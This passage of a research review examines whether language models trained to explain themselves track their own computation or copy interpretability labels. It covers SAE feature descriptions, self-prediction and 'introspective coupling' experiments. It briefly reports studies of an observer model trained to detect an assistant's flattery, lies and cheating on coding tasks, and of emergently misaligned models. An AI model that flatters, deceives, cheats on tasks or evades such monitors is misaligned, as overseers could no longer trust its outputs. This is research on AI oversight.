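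Differences in design could account for much of that. In the hint experiment, Llama learned the task badly, so it was a weak comparison. On the CHIVE claims, all four trained models matched Opus or came close. The CHIVE transcripts also included the target's response, while the explainers in the hint experiment had to work out the target's answer. Giving both models the answer removes much of the benefit of self-simulation. As with patching, adding the target's answer to the hint experiment's prompts would show how much of Qwen's advantage came from working out that answer.

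The CHIVE test may also have left little room for an advantage. Opus did about as well as the trained models using only the transcript, so the transcript may contain enough information to predict most of the predictable claims. Some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edited prompt.

### Later comparisons

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) ran a similar comparison, using reinforcement learning to train models to estimate how likely an edit was to change the target's answer. As in the hint experiment, Qwen3-8B could beat Llama-3.1-8B even at predicting Llama. But when they paired Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B, they found an advantage for self-prediction. They conclude that the explainer's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is explaining itself.

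Zeng and colleagues' benchmark also partly corrects for differences between targets. If a target's answer changes on only 5% of examples, a model that always predicts "no change" is right 95% of the time. The benchmark therefore measures how much a model improves on a simple rule based only on the target's overall rates. This corrects for targets that rarely change their answers, but not for targets whose changes are easier to predict.

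*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the largest recent advantage for a model explaining itself. Qwen3.6-27B was trained to answer questions about its own conversations in a separate "observer" role. The observer had an average AUC of 0.907 on five tests, which included detecting flattery, lies and attempts to cheat on coding tasks. Two larger models from other developers, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, were trained on the same data about Qwen and averaged 0.684 and 0.647.

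Those two models were weak baselines, however. GLM-5.3, another outside model, reached 0.828 by reading the transcripts with no training on Qwen. Qwen itself, before any training as an observer, reached 0.793 when it read its conversations as ordinary text. The cross-trained models therefore missed much that was visible in the transcripts, which may explain most of the 0.22 gap between the observer and Inkling-Small. The 0.08 gap between the observer and GLM-5.3 is a more cautious estimate of the observer's advantage, but it includes whatever the observer learned from the training data. The researchers didn't run the test in reverse, with Inkling-Small or Nemotron as the target. They leave open whether the observer introspects or has just learned to model Qwen's behaviour.

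Tests on models without special training also give conflicting results. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models explained their own behaviour, and other models used the explanations to predict what the first models would do. Self-explanations improved these predictions more than explanations from other model families did, even when the outside explainer was stronger. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports the opposite pattern when models predicted their own later behaviour from a record of their past behaviour. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they did, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records reached 0.28.

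These two results may be compatible. A model's explanation can reveal its tendencies because the same weights produced both the explanation and the behaviour. This helps another model that has no record of the behaviour and so knows little about those tendencies, but it may not need the explanation once it has the record.

### Whether being the same model matters, or only being similar

Even in a fair comparison, a model may explain itself better than an unrelated model does merely because similar models predict each other well, and every model is most similar to itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tried to separate the effect of similarity from introspection with 21 open models.

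They measured each model's preference between two sentences or words in two ways. The direct measure was how much more probability the model gave to one option than to the other. The stated measure was its answer to a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If model A introspects, its stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model B. In simplified form, they fitted

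$$\operatorname{corr}(\text{stated}_A, \text{direct}_B) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{similarity}(A,B) + \beta_2\,\mathbf{1}[A = B]$$

and introspection would make $\beta_2$ positive.

Some of the models differed only in the random seed used for training, so they were very similar. More similar models predicted each other better. But after accounting for similarity, the researchers found that models had no added advantage in predicting themselves, either on grammar or on choosing the next word. On grammar, the correlation between a model's stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25.

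Song and colleagues argue that Binder's experiments didn't control for similarity in this way, since GPT-4o and Llama differ in many respects. The criticism is fair, but their null result is weak evidence about trained explainers because they only prompted their models, and a model might need training before it can report what it has access to. A stronger test would train a nearly identical model on the target's behaviour and see whether the target still does better. The feature-description experiment came close to this, and the closely related Llama-3-8B did just as well as the target.

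*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a reading that fits both sets of results. On this reading, models predict themselves better than they predict others because they have access to their own learned abstractions, but this advantage doesn't show that they are explicitly aware of how they process information.

### What a win or a tie can establish

If B learned the task properly and A still explains itself better than B explains A, A used something beyond the training examples. This doesn't show that A tracked its own mechanism, since A might have simulated its answer or read its own activations more easily than B could.

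A can beat B even if it has learned to copy the method. Suppose the direction $v$ responds only to financial centres, but the feature-description method labels it "city names". A can read $v$ easily and has learned to choose broad categories as the method does, so it answers "city names". B misreads $v$ and answers "sports teams". A wins because its answer matches the method's incorrect label.

A tie also doesn't show that the models learned to copy an interpretability method's outputs. Given enough examples, B could learn that misleading parameter names cause Gemma's mistakes, and correctly predict what happens when someone renames the parameters. If Gemma trained on the same examples and made the same predictions, the two would tie even though both were right about the cause. The CHIVE labels also record the target's measured behaviour, so they gave the models in that study no systematic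 errors from an interpretability method to copy.

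## Whether explainers can be more accurate than their labels

Two groups have trained explainers whose descriptions of features score higher than the labels used to train them. If an explainer had only learned to predict a method's labels, its descriptions should be no more accurate than those labels, so this is probably the hardest finding to reconcile with the copying view.

### A frozen model with a small adapter

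Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, built an explainer that can learn almost nothing about individual features. They start from SelfIE, the untrained baseline in the feature-description experiment, and leave the target model unchanged. Their one addition is a small trained adapter that changes the vector $h$ before it goes into the prompt:

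$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number that sets the vector's length, and $b$ is a vector that is the same for every input. For Llama-3.1-8B, $\alpha$ and $b$ together have 4,097 trained parameters, while the model's own 8 billion stay frozen.

The main training sets were 45,418 SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 61,521 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which the company Goodfire released with automatically generated descriptions. Pepper and colleagues trained other adapters on Llama Scope, the family of SAEs that Li and colleagues used, and on about 50,000 Wikipedia topics. For each topic, they took the model's activation on "Tell me about [topic]", subtracted the average over all topics, and paired the resulting vector with descriptions written by Claude. Training always adjusts only the adapter, to make the label more probable.

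The adapter applies the same $\alpha$ and $b$ to every feature, so it cannot store facts about individual features. Any difference between two descriptions must come from how the frozen model processes the two vectors. Unlike a fine-tuned copy, the explainer is also the same model as the one it explains.

### Scoring a description without its label

An explainer can only score higher than its labels on a test that doesn't use them as the correct answers. Pepper and colleagues used two such tests.

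In generation scoring, which EleutherAI introduced, a language model receives the description and writes short texts that fit it. The target model then processes those texts, and the hit rate is the share that activate the feature. Suppose again that $v$ responds only to financial centres. Given "city names", the language model might write ten texts, four of which mention Tokyo or London, for a hit rate of 40%. "Financial centres" would score close to 100%, but so would "Tokyo", which leaves out most of what activates $v$. EleutherAI warned that generation scoring can miss part of a feature's range in this way.

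Detection scoring treats the description as a classifier, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) puts it. A judge reads the description and a mixed set of passages, then predicts which passages activate the feature. Pepper and colleagues report the F1 score of these predictions. "Tokyo" scores badly because it misses the passages about New York. "City names" scores well unless the set includes a passage about Leeds, which doesn't activate the feature. Detection scoring is therefore lenient towards broad descriptions, while generation scoring is lenient towards narrow ones.

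### Scores above the labels

Because SelfIE is sensitive to the vector's length, Pepper and colleagues generated six descriptions per feature, one at each of six vector lengths. They picked the description with the highest score and scored it again on fresh text, so that a lucky first result would not count. For a fair comparison, they also gave each training label six attempts, using either six identical copies or the original and five paraphrases.

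The adapter for the 70B model had a hit rate of 71.4% on held-out features, compared with 54.8% for the training labels and 63.4% for the paraphrased labels. Rewording the labels and keeping the best version closed about half of the gap between the training labels and the adapter. That gain came from testing several candidates against the target model, which anyone could do with any set of labels. The remaining eight points are the adapter's own advantage.

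Results on the 8B model were less clear. These are the hit rates, in per cent:

| Source of the descriptions | Goodfire features | Llama Scope features |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on Goodfire labels | 62.8 | 50.1 |
| Adapter trained on Llama Scope labels | 56.4 | 49.2 |
| Adapter trained on Wikipedia topics | 49.7 | 41.1 |
| No adapter training (SelfIE) | 40.4 | 31.3 |
| Training labels, six copies | 59.0 | 41.9 |
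| Training labels, original and five paraphrases | 62.2 | 44.7 |

The adapter only matched the paraphrases on Goodfire features and on Gemma-2-9B, where it scored 38.9% against their 39.1%. On detection scoring of the Llama Scope features, the labels did slightly better, with an F1 of 0.821 against 0.814 for the best adapter.

Pepper and colleagues also chose the best of the six descriptions separately for each test, so the two scores can come from different descriptions. In one of the most extreme cases, "Technical and historical explanations of software and technology" had an F1 score of 0.86 and a hit rate of zero. For the same feature, "Windows operating system release history and timeline" had a hit rate of 100% and an F1 score of zero. An explainer can therefore score well on both tests even if none of its descriptions scores well on both.

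For example, one Goodfire feature shares the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet" with 50 other features. Only 2% of the texts written from this label activated the feature, compared with 100% of those written from the adapter's description, "Event listener and callback function definitions in code". (An event listener is code that runs when something happens, such as a click.) The untrained model's answers at three lengths included "a small hill or mound of earth", which scored 0%, and a device that detects and reports an event, which scored 17%. The second answer suggests that the model could identify part of the vector's meaning even without training.

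Pepper and colleagues say they picked this example for effect, but they also counted similar ones, which were rare. For 30 of 4,541 held-out Goodfire features of the 8B model, no version of the label ever activated the feature, while a description from the explainer did so ten times out of ten. The same was true of 87 of 3,243 Llama Scope features.

The explainers that Li and colleagues trained outscored their labels by a smaller margin. The trained copy of the target model had a simulator score of 45.1, compared with 43.3 for the labels. Llama-3-8B and the 70B model with a fitted projection also outscored the labels, so an explainer doesn't have to be a copy of the target model to be more accurate than its labels by this measure.

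They also examined 100 answers that the judge had scored zero for not matching the label. They attributed 43.5% of these failures to vague or wrong labels, 11% to mistakes by the judge, and 18% to features so rarely active that they are hard to describe. Only 27% were errors by the explainer. In one case of a wrong label, the feature was active on phrases like "rather than" and "not". The label was about computational and algorithmic processes, while the explainer described "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts".

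However, the 100 sampled answers all scored zero because they departed from their labels. The sample therefore includes cases where the explainer avoided a label's error, but none where it reproduced one. If the explainer had described the "rather than" feature as algorithmic processes, its answer would have received full marks and would not have been sampled. Estimating how often the explainer copies errors would require checking answers that scored well.

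### What the labels taught the adapter

Most of what the adapter learns from the labels is their form. Pepper and colleagues trained adapters of different sizes on Llama Scope features and measured the loss on held-out labels, averaged over the tokens of each label:

| Adapter | Trained numbers | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.834 |
| $\alpha h$ | 1 | 4.543 |
| $\alpha h + b$ | 4,097 | 1.787 |
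| $\alpha h + b$ plus a low-rank term | 528,000 | 1.619 |
| $Wh + b$, with a full matrix $W$ | 16.8 million | 1.743 |

Adding $b$ lowers the loss by 2.76, about 85% of the best adapter's total improvement. But $b$ is the same for every feature, so by itself it provides no information about any of them.

Pepper and colleagues gave the adapters a vector of zeros, which leaves only $b$, to see what information $b$ carries. The Goodfire adapter produced "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives", and the Llama Scope adapter produced "references to specific locations and their characteristics". Both are plausible as feature labels, but neither describes a particular feature. The Wikipedia adapter produced "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin".

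They also trained an adapter on the Goodfire labels converted to capitals. When they inserted vectors at a small length, so that $b$ dominated, every description came out in capitals, but at the largest length only 1.4% did. For the event-listener feature, the shortest vector gave "THE ASSISTANT IS EXPLAINING HOW TO USE A NEW CONCEPT OR FEATURE", and a longer one gave "EVENT HANDLING AND CALLBACKS IN PROGRAMMING". Across 1,000 features, this adapter's hit rate was 60.7%, nearly the same as the ordinary adapter's 61.8%.

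So one explainer can give both kinds of answer about one feature. Its answer is generic and in the style of the labels when $b$ dominates, and specific to the feature when the vector has more weight.

These results also show why a fall in loss is a poor measure of an explainer's accuracy. A loss of 4.543 means that the model gives the label's tokens a geometric mean probability of about 1%, and a loss of 1.787 means about 17%. Much of that increase can come from predicting that a label will begin with "The assistant" or "references to" and end after one phrase. Conversely, a correct description in lower-case letters would have a very high loss against a label in capitals. Adding the low-rank term lowers the loss further, but on Goodfire features of the 8B model, the resulting adapter's descriptions activated the features less often than the simple adapter's (a hit rate of 59.2% against 62.8%).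 On Llama Scope, however, the adapter with the low-rank term did better at detection.

The largest adapter comes closest to memorizing individual labels. It replaces the single number $\alpha$ with a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix $W$, which can map each direction differently. Its loss fell to 0.64 on the training labels but stayed at 1.743 on held-out ones. SAE features point in directions that span nearly the whole space. If a set of vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$ is linearly independent, some matrix $W$ satisfies $Wh_i = z_i$ for any outputs $z_i$, including outputs that make the model generate each label. There are more training features than dimensions, so $W$ can't do this perfectly, but it can do it well enough to act as a lookup table, which doesn't help with new features.

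For the Wikipedia vectors, by contrast, the full matrix was the best adapter, and its descriptions led a search system to the correct held-out topic 93.7% of the time. Over 90% of these vectors' variance lies in about 200 dimensions, so only around 800,000 of the matrix's numbers have much effect, too few to memorise 50,000 topics separately. This is Pepper and colleagues' leading explanation for the full matrix's success. They ruled out another, that each topic had more labels.

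### What beating the labels rules out

The copying view is wrong about these explainers if it means that they repeat the labels item by item. An explainer that did so could not describe a feature better than its label does, and the simple adapter could not store the labels.

The Wikipedia adapter is even harder to reconcile with this view. Its training included no feature descriptions, so it can't have learned the labelling method's habits. Yet its descriptions of Llama Scope features had a hit rate of 41.1%, close to the labels' 41.9%. It did much worse on detection scoring, probably because it tends to name specific topics. The frozen model evidently supplies most of the content, and training mainly teaches it to express that content as a description.

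An explainer could be more accurate than its labels and still have learned only the method's outputs. As with noisy Shapley values, it can average out random errors in its labels and end up closer to what the method would return with unlimited passages and repeated runs. Pepper and colleagues compare their result to a regression line that is more accurate than the noisy points it was fitted to. Such an explainer would still share every error that remains in the method's output once the noise is removed. Distinguishing it from an explainer that has learned the model's mechanism requires cases where the method is systematically wrong, and neither study selected such cases.

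The scores can't separate them either, because they use the same criterion as the method. The method describes when a feature is active, and generation, detection and simulator scores all test whether that description predicts the feature's activity. The method and the scores therefore both miss features that matter mainly for their effect on the output, like the one in Pythia that promoted "she" and "her".

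Paulo and colleagues proposed intervention scoring for such features. Researchers activate the feature artificially while the model writes, and then measure how much more probable the description $z$ becomes to a judge who reads the altered text instead of normal text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{altered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

Neither Pepper's group nor Li's scored its explainers this way. Doing so would be useful because the labels come from a method that never measures the effects of an intervention, so an explainer that scored higher than its labels on this test would have learned something they do not contain.

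*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) provides another reason not to treat these scores as evidence about mechanism. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained models. A network with random weights has learned no computation, so its describable features presumably reflect patterns in the text that survive random processing. A description can therefore score well without identifying anything the model has learned to do.

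Still, measuring the feature's activity is the right way to answer "what inputs activate $v$?", and the measurement comes from the target model, not from the interpretability method. When the explainer's "event listener" activates a feature and the label's "complete a code snippet" doesn't, the explainer is right about the target model and the label is wrong. The explainer has then correctly described what the direction represents, but not how the model computes it or what later layers do with it. The explainer could also have reached the right answer by decoding the vector into a few words, such as "callback" and "click", and summarising them, as the input-reading view proposes.

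### Unstated steps in two-step questions

One of Pepper and colleagues' experiments seems to go further, because it concerns a step in the model's reasoning. Given "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct immediately answers "Athens". It may first identify Plato, whom they call the bridge entity and who appears in neither the question nor the answer. They used 500 such questions, all of which the model could answer immediately and whose bridge entity it could name when asked. For each question, they had the explainer describe the activations at every layer and token.

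With a trained adapter, the explainer named the bridge entity for 91.0% of the questions, compared with 56.4% without one. A question counted as a success if any of its roughly 6,400 descriptions named the entity. On questions where both versions succeeded, 4.26% of the trained explainer's descriptions contained the name, compared with 0.38% of the untrained one's. This elevenfold increase is better evidence of improvement than the success rates, but someone who didn't know the answer would have to find it among thousands of descriptions that mostly mention other things.

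The 91.0% figure also comes from the Wikipedia adapter, whose labels did not come from an interpretability method. The adapter trained on SAE labels reached 66.4%, ten points higher than without training. Many of its descriptions just named the current token, as many SAE labels do. The gain is therefore modest for explainers trained on a method's outputs.

It is also uncertain whether the explainer reports the model's inference or its own. An explainer that reads a vector for *The Republic* can supply "Plato" from its own knowledge, just as an Activation Oracle might infer that a user is Irish. The Wikipedia labels may encourage this, since Claude's instructions gave "the author of Die Lorelei", which links a work to its author, as a good description of Heinrich Heine. On their project page, Pepper and colleagues show results for a question about the author of *Twenty Love Poems and a Song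 of Despair*. At the word "Poems", in two of the early layers, nine out of ten descriptions already named Pablo Neruda, although the prompt had not yet mentioned a birthplace. The model may have been working out the first step, but the result fits equally well with the explainer recognising the title. A simple control would be a sentence that mentions the book but doesn't need its author, such as one about its price. If Neruda appeared as often there, his name would be little evidence of two-step reasoning.

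Even if the target model did represent Neruda, it might not have used that representation to answer "Chile". It could have learned a direct association between the book and the country, with the author's name active alongside it. The name also appears in the later layers at the last position before the answer, where the model could use it, but this doesn't show that it affected the output. Activation patching could test whether it did by replacing Neruda's representation with that of an author from another country. If the answer changed to that author's country, the explainer would have named a step that the model's answer depended on.

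## Whether explanations change when the model changes

Researchers don't need to find errors in the labels first to test whether an explainer copies them or tracks the model. They collect explanations of a model's behaviour once and train the model on them. This training, or other training alongside it, changes the behaviour while the labels stay fixed. Where the behaviour has changed, an explainer that learned to reproduce the labels gives the old explanation, while one that draws on the model's current computation gives a new one. The questions on which the two explanations differ form a disagreement set.

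Li listed this shift as a practical problem when she set out the research programme, because a model trained to explain itself may change until its labels are no longer true of it. But her definition of introspection also requires a model's explanations to change when the model does. For example, if developers train a medical model to be less swayed by users' suggestions, its explanations should reflect that change.

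Binder and colleagues ran an early version of the test. They trained GPT-4o to predict simple properties of its own answers, then trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This second round included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour, but it also changed the model's answers to other prompts. Where the answers had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. GPT-4 gave similar results and GPT-3.5 weaker ones.

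### Training on explanations of an earlier model

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to explanations of what influenced an answer. Each question contains an input with a cue and asks how the model's answer would change without the cue. The correct explanation states whether the answer would change and what it would be. Without training on this task, Qwen3-8B, the main model in the study, got only 14–18% of the explanations exactly right.

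They trained a separate copy of Qwen on each of three tasks:

- **Hints.** The inputs are 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions, and the cue is a line such as "Hint: A".
- **Moral judgements.** The inputs are 24,966 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The cue is a system prompt that frames the story as someone else's post, which can make the model less inclined to flatter the writer.
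- **Refusals.** The inputs are about 23,000 harmless and harmful requests, and the cue is a system prompt that gives the user a role, such as a sex-education teacher. Another language model judges whether each response is a refusal.

Let $M_0$ be the original model and $M$ the model in training. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,e)}\big[-\log p_M(e \mid q)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{M_0}(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_M(y \mid x)\big)\big]$$

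The first term is the usual loss for an explainer, where $e$ is the explanation that was true of $M_0$. The second term is a behavioural regulariser with weight $\lambda$ (1 in the main experiments), which penalises $M$ for answering ordinary inputs $x$ differently from $M_0$. Both terms take their targets from $M_0$, and neither rewards an explanation for being true of the current $M$.

The regulariser reduces the drift in behaviour but does not remove it. Suppose an exam question asks for the capital of Australia, with Sydney as option A and Canberra as option B, and the prompt includes "Hint: A". The model's behaviour might change like this:

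| | Answer with the hint | Answer without the hint | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | A | B | Would change to B |
| After training | B | B | Would not change from B |

The label still gives the first explanation, so an explainer that has learned to predict the labels should answer "would change to B", which is now false.

In cases like this, the trained models usually gave the explanation that fitted their current behaviour. They did so in 79% of the disagreements on hints, 82% of those on moral judgements and 63% of those on refusals. Guo and colleagues call this effect introspective coupling and replicated it on the hint task with four other models, including Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

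The refusal result is the weakest, perhaps because the explainer had to predict a judge's verdict on a whole response instead of a single letter. The training data also contained almost no cases where removing the role led to a refusal, and the explainer never learned to predict one.

The overall scores understate the effect, because the old and new explanations are usually the same. Let $d$ be the share of test questions on which they differ. On those questions, let $s$ be the share where the explainer gives the new explanation and $o$ the share where it gives the old one. Then

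$$\text{match with current behaviour} - \text{match with old labels} = d\,(s - o)$$

On hints, the explanations matched the model's current behaviour about 88% of the time and the old labels 78.5% of the time. If the explainer gave the old explanation in the 21% of disagreements between the two where it didn't match current behaviour, then $s - o$ is 0.79 − 0.21 = 0.58, and current behaviour and the old labels disagree on about 16% of the questions.

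### What happens without the regulariser

When Guo and colleagues removed the regulariser by setting $\lambda = 0$, the result reversed, and the explanations matched the old labels better than the model's current behaviour. The labels and the starting model were unchanged, so this one term in the loss determined which of the two the explanations matched better.

Holding a model close to its old behaviour makes its explanations follow its new behaviour, probably because the regulariser keeps the training labels mostly true of the current model. During regularised training on hints, Qwen's answers with and without the hint both matched the original model's on about 86% of questions. An explainer that works out its own current answers and reports them therefore gets the label right at least that often. Without the regulariser, the figure fell to about 54%, mostly because the answers with the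 hint changed within the first 1,000 steps. Reporting current behaviour then gives the wrong label much more often, so training pushes the explainer away from doing it.

On this account, the argument from the training loss applies only with unlimited data, when an explainer would still do best by predicting the old labels exactly. With limited data, an explainer may more easily learn to use answers the model already computes than to store a separate record of how an earlier version behaved, even though using those answers fits slightly fewer labels.

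Karvonen and colleagues tried a similar penalty without success. The penalty kept the change in behaviour about as small as that caused by storing a model's weights at 4 bits instead of 16. Because behaviour changed so little, old and new explanations would rarely differ, so the experiment could not show much about coupling.

### Whether the new behaviour was just easier to explain

Training might have made Qwen's answers more regular. An explainer that had learned only general patterns would then happen to match the new behaviour better than the old. In the extreme case, the model would stop following hints and always explain that its answer would not change.

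Guo and colleagues found that each kind of behaviour remained about as common as before, and the F1 scores for predicting "would change" and "would not change" were both above 88%.

They also trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the behaviour and explanations of the regularised model. If the new behaviour were easier to explain, this copy should have scored higher at explaining it than the regularised model did at explaining the original behaviour. Both scored 78.5%. The regularised model scored about 88% on the same explanations, which describe its own behaviour, although it had never trained on them.

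This is also a strict test of whether a model explains itself better than another model can, because the two explainers started from identical weights. The fresh copy's behaviour also changed during training, and the copy explained its new behaviour better than the behaviour it had been trained to explain.

The main experiment here also rules out a simpler shortcut. *Can LLMs Introspect?* found that, in the self-report tests it studied, a linear classifier that saw only the input embeddings did as well as the model itself. In the main experiment, such a classifier would have learned from the old labels, so nothing would lead it to favour the new behaviour where the two differ.

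### When coupling appears

Guo and colleagues proposed that coupling depends on how often the labels match the model's current behaviour throughout training, and they tested this in several ways on the hint task.

Varying the regulariser's weight, $\lambda$, supported the idea. Coupling appeared once $\lambda$ reached about 0.005, which is also when the model's behaviour became much closer to the original model's. But this result doesn't show whether coupling requires the model to stay close to its labels or to the original model.

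To separate the two, they rewrote the labels at every training step. A fraction $\nu$ of the labels matched the model's current behaviour, and the rest were random wrong answers. Coupling appeared when $\nu$ was at least 0.7. At 0.6 or below, the explanations matched neither the current nor the original behaviour well. The model's similarity to its original self stayed at about 50% throughout, so coupling depended on how often the labels matched the model's current behaviour.

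The threshold of 0.7 probably doesn't hold in general. Even at 0.6, the true explanation is more common than all the false ones together, so an ideal learner would still find it. Guo and colleagues also ran this experiment at five times their usual learning rate, because at the usual rate the wrong labels did little harm even when common.

In another experiment, Guo and colleagues replaced some or all of Qwen's labels with explanations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's behaviour, while still regularising Qwen towards its own original answers. The two models' explanations agreed on only 53% of questions. At every mixture of labels, Qwen's explanations matched its own current behaviour better than they matched the labels it was trained on. This was true even with only Llama's labels, although the match with Qwen's own behaviour fell from 88% to 69%.

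This result is strong evidence against simple copying, but it does not fit the threshold well. Qwen's behaviour remained about 55% similar to Llama's, so the labels probably matched Qwen's behaviour far less than 70% of the time. Coupling may have persisted because of the lower learning rate, or because Llama's answers differ from Qwen's in ways that are harder to learn than Qwen's own behaviour.

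Results with low-rank updates suggest that label agreement is not the only factor. The effect was absent at ranks up to 80, appeared at rank 96 and increased up to rank 256, although the behaviour drifted at every rank. Karvonen and colleagues used rank 64 for their self-prediction training, and *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* used rank 32 for its observer. Nobody has shown whether the same threshold applies to their tasks.

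The clearest evidence against the hypothesis comes from varying the learning rate. Guo and colleagues tried six rates between 0.000005 and 0.0001. Higher rates moved the model further from its original behaviour, and therefore from its labels, so under the hypothesis coupling should have weakened. Instead, the gap between the two scores was absent at the lowest rate, where the model had changed least, and widened at higher rates. Guo and colleagues suggest that large updates may push the explanation through computation the model already uses for its answers, but they leave the question open.

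Part of the widening may come from the measure itself, because the gap is $d(s - o)$ and more drift increases $d$. If $d$ rose from 16% to 40% while $s - o$ fell from 0.58 to 0.30, the gap would grow from about 9 to 12 points even though the explainer favoured its current behaviour less strongly. The share of disagreements resolved each way would be a better measure for comparing learning rates. Still, the hypothesis predicts that the preference will disappear when agreement is low enough, and it did not.

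Guo and colleagues write in the abstract of the conference version that coupling occurs "only when" the labels stay sufficiently similar to the model's behaviour. The learning-rate results do not support a claim this strong.

### Behaviour that comes from other training

The main experiment does not show whether the explanations followed the behaviour or the behaviour moved towards the explanations. The second is possible because explanation training itself caused the drift. In the example about Australia, suppose the model wrongly learns to explain that its answer would stay at B. The same weight changes might make it answer B when the hint is present. The explanation would then be true even though it had not followed a change in behaviour.

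To test this, Guo and colleagues changed Qwen's behaviour with separate data. They wrote exam questions about nonsense science, such as one about the "Lomar schema" for classifying crystals, with made-up words as the answer options. Qwen learned answers to some of these questions while it learned to explain its behaviour on ordinary exam questions. It received no explanations for the invented questions.

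The model nevertheless explained its own behaviour correctly on 90.5% of the invented questions whose answers it had learned, and on 79.8% of invented questions it had never seen. A model trained only on the ordinary questions did no better than chance at explaining the first model's behaviour on invented questions.

World knowledge doesn't help here because the questions have no true answers. On the unseen questions, Qwen usually followed the hint when given one and otherwise spread its choices almost evenly over the four options. A rule that always said "would change" would therefore be right about 75% of the time. But the explainer also had to name the option it would choose without the hint, and guessing among the other three would lower the rule's score to about 25%. To reach 79.8%, the explainer must have drawn on its own tendency to prefer some nonsense words to others.

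More realistic training gave the same pattern. Guo and colleagues mixed explanation training on hints with ordinary chatbot conversations, or with unusually warm replies of a kind known to increase flattery. They mixed explanation training on refusals with web text, or with blunt refusals of harmful requests. In all four cases, the explanations fitted the model's new behaviour better than its original behaviour. They also fitted the new behaviour better than explanations from a model without the extra training did. This second result makes it much less likely that the behaviour had simply moved towards the explanations.

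Models' descriptions of themselves can also shift without explanation training. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that became broadly harmful through fine-tuning rated themselves as more harmful. Their ratings moved back towards normal after further training corrected the behaviour. The effect was clear in models fine-tuned on trivia, but weaker and less consistent in those fine-tuned on code. A general shift like this is easier to produce than a correct answer about a particular question, because one change in the character a model adopts could affect both how it acts and how it describes itself.

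The observer in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* had the same problem with outdated labels. The researchers also kept the model's ordinary behaviour close to the original so that the observer would not learn to describe an assistant that "no longer exists". The observer's average AUC fell only from 0.907 to 0.899 on conversations with the changed assistant. However, it could read the assistant's replies in both cases, and the researchers did not separate out the prompts on which the two versions behave differently. The scores therefore show that the observer remained useful, but not whether its judgements changed with the assistant.

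### Patching the explainer

Guo and colleagues also used activation patching to look for a link inside the model between its behaviour and its explanations. They took pairs of exam questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to the first question but not to the second. They copied an activation from the first question's run into the second's, at a single layer and token, and measured how much the answer changed. They then made the same patch while the model was explaining itself and measured how much the explanation changed.

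They expressed both effects as a normalised logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible output before it converts the scores to probabilities. If $\ell$ is the logit for the relevant output, the effect of a patch is

$$\mathrm{NLD} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{recipient}}}{\ell_{\text{source}} - \ell_{\text{recipient}}}$$

The value is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it fully reproduces the output of the run it came from. Each pair of layer and token has one value for the answer and one for the explanation.

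In the regularised model, patches that changed the answer more also tended to change the explanation more, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two effects. The correlation was 0.527 in the model trained without the regulariser and 0.20 in the original model.

Some correlation would appear even if the model computed its answer and its explanation separately. Both depend on the question and the hint, so a patch that replaces information about either input should affect both outputs. The unregularised model is the best control for this. It received the same inputs and had learned much of the explanation task, but its correlation was far lower. The original model is a weaker control because it could hardly do the task, so its explanations were unlikely to change in the same way.

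The evidence is also incomplete, because the 0.89 concerns only the answer the model gives with the hint, and a correct explanation also depends on the answer it would give without the hint. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis for the answer without the hint. They found a positive correlation when they patched from a question where the answer would change into one where it would not, but none in the other direction, and they have no explanation for the asymmetry. The effects were about half as large, and the measurement was noisier because the patched tokens differed between the two questions.

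### What a shared cause establishes

Together, the patching and the invented questions are good evidence that the explanations depend on computation that also produces the behaviour. This would explain why the explanations stay correct when the labels go out of date, which simple copying of the labels cannot account for.

But an explanation can depend on a computation without describing it. Suppose one model follows a hint because it treats the hint as evidence from a knowledgeable source, while another copies the last option letter in the prompt. If both answer A with the hint and B without it, "would change to B" is the correct explanation for both. It describes only how the output depends on the input, so it doesn't distinguish the two mechanisms.

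A model can produce such an explanation through self-simulation alone. If it compares its own answers with and without the hint, its explanation will change whenever its behaviour does, and a patch that alters the answer will tend to alter the explanation. Guo and colleagues do not claim that their models are aware of their own processing or have complete access to it.

It is also uncertain whether coupling would help with labels that were wrong from the start. The old explanations in these experiments accurately described an earlier model, and the current model could replace them by computing its new answers. But if a feature is labelled "city names" and its direction responds only to financial centres, the model cannot correct the label by answering an exam question twice. It would have to use information about what activates that direction, and the experiments did not test whether explanation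 training teaches a model to do so.

### An oracle that reads a word but does not report it

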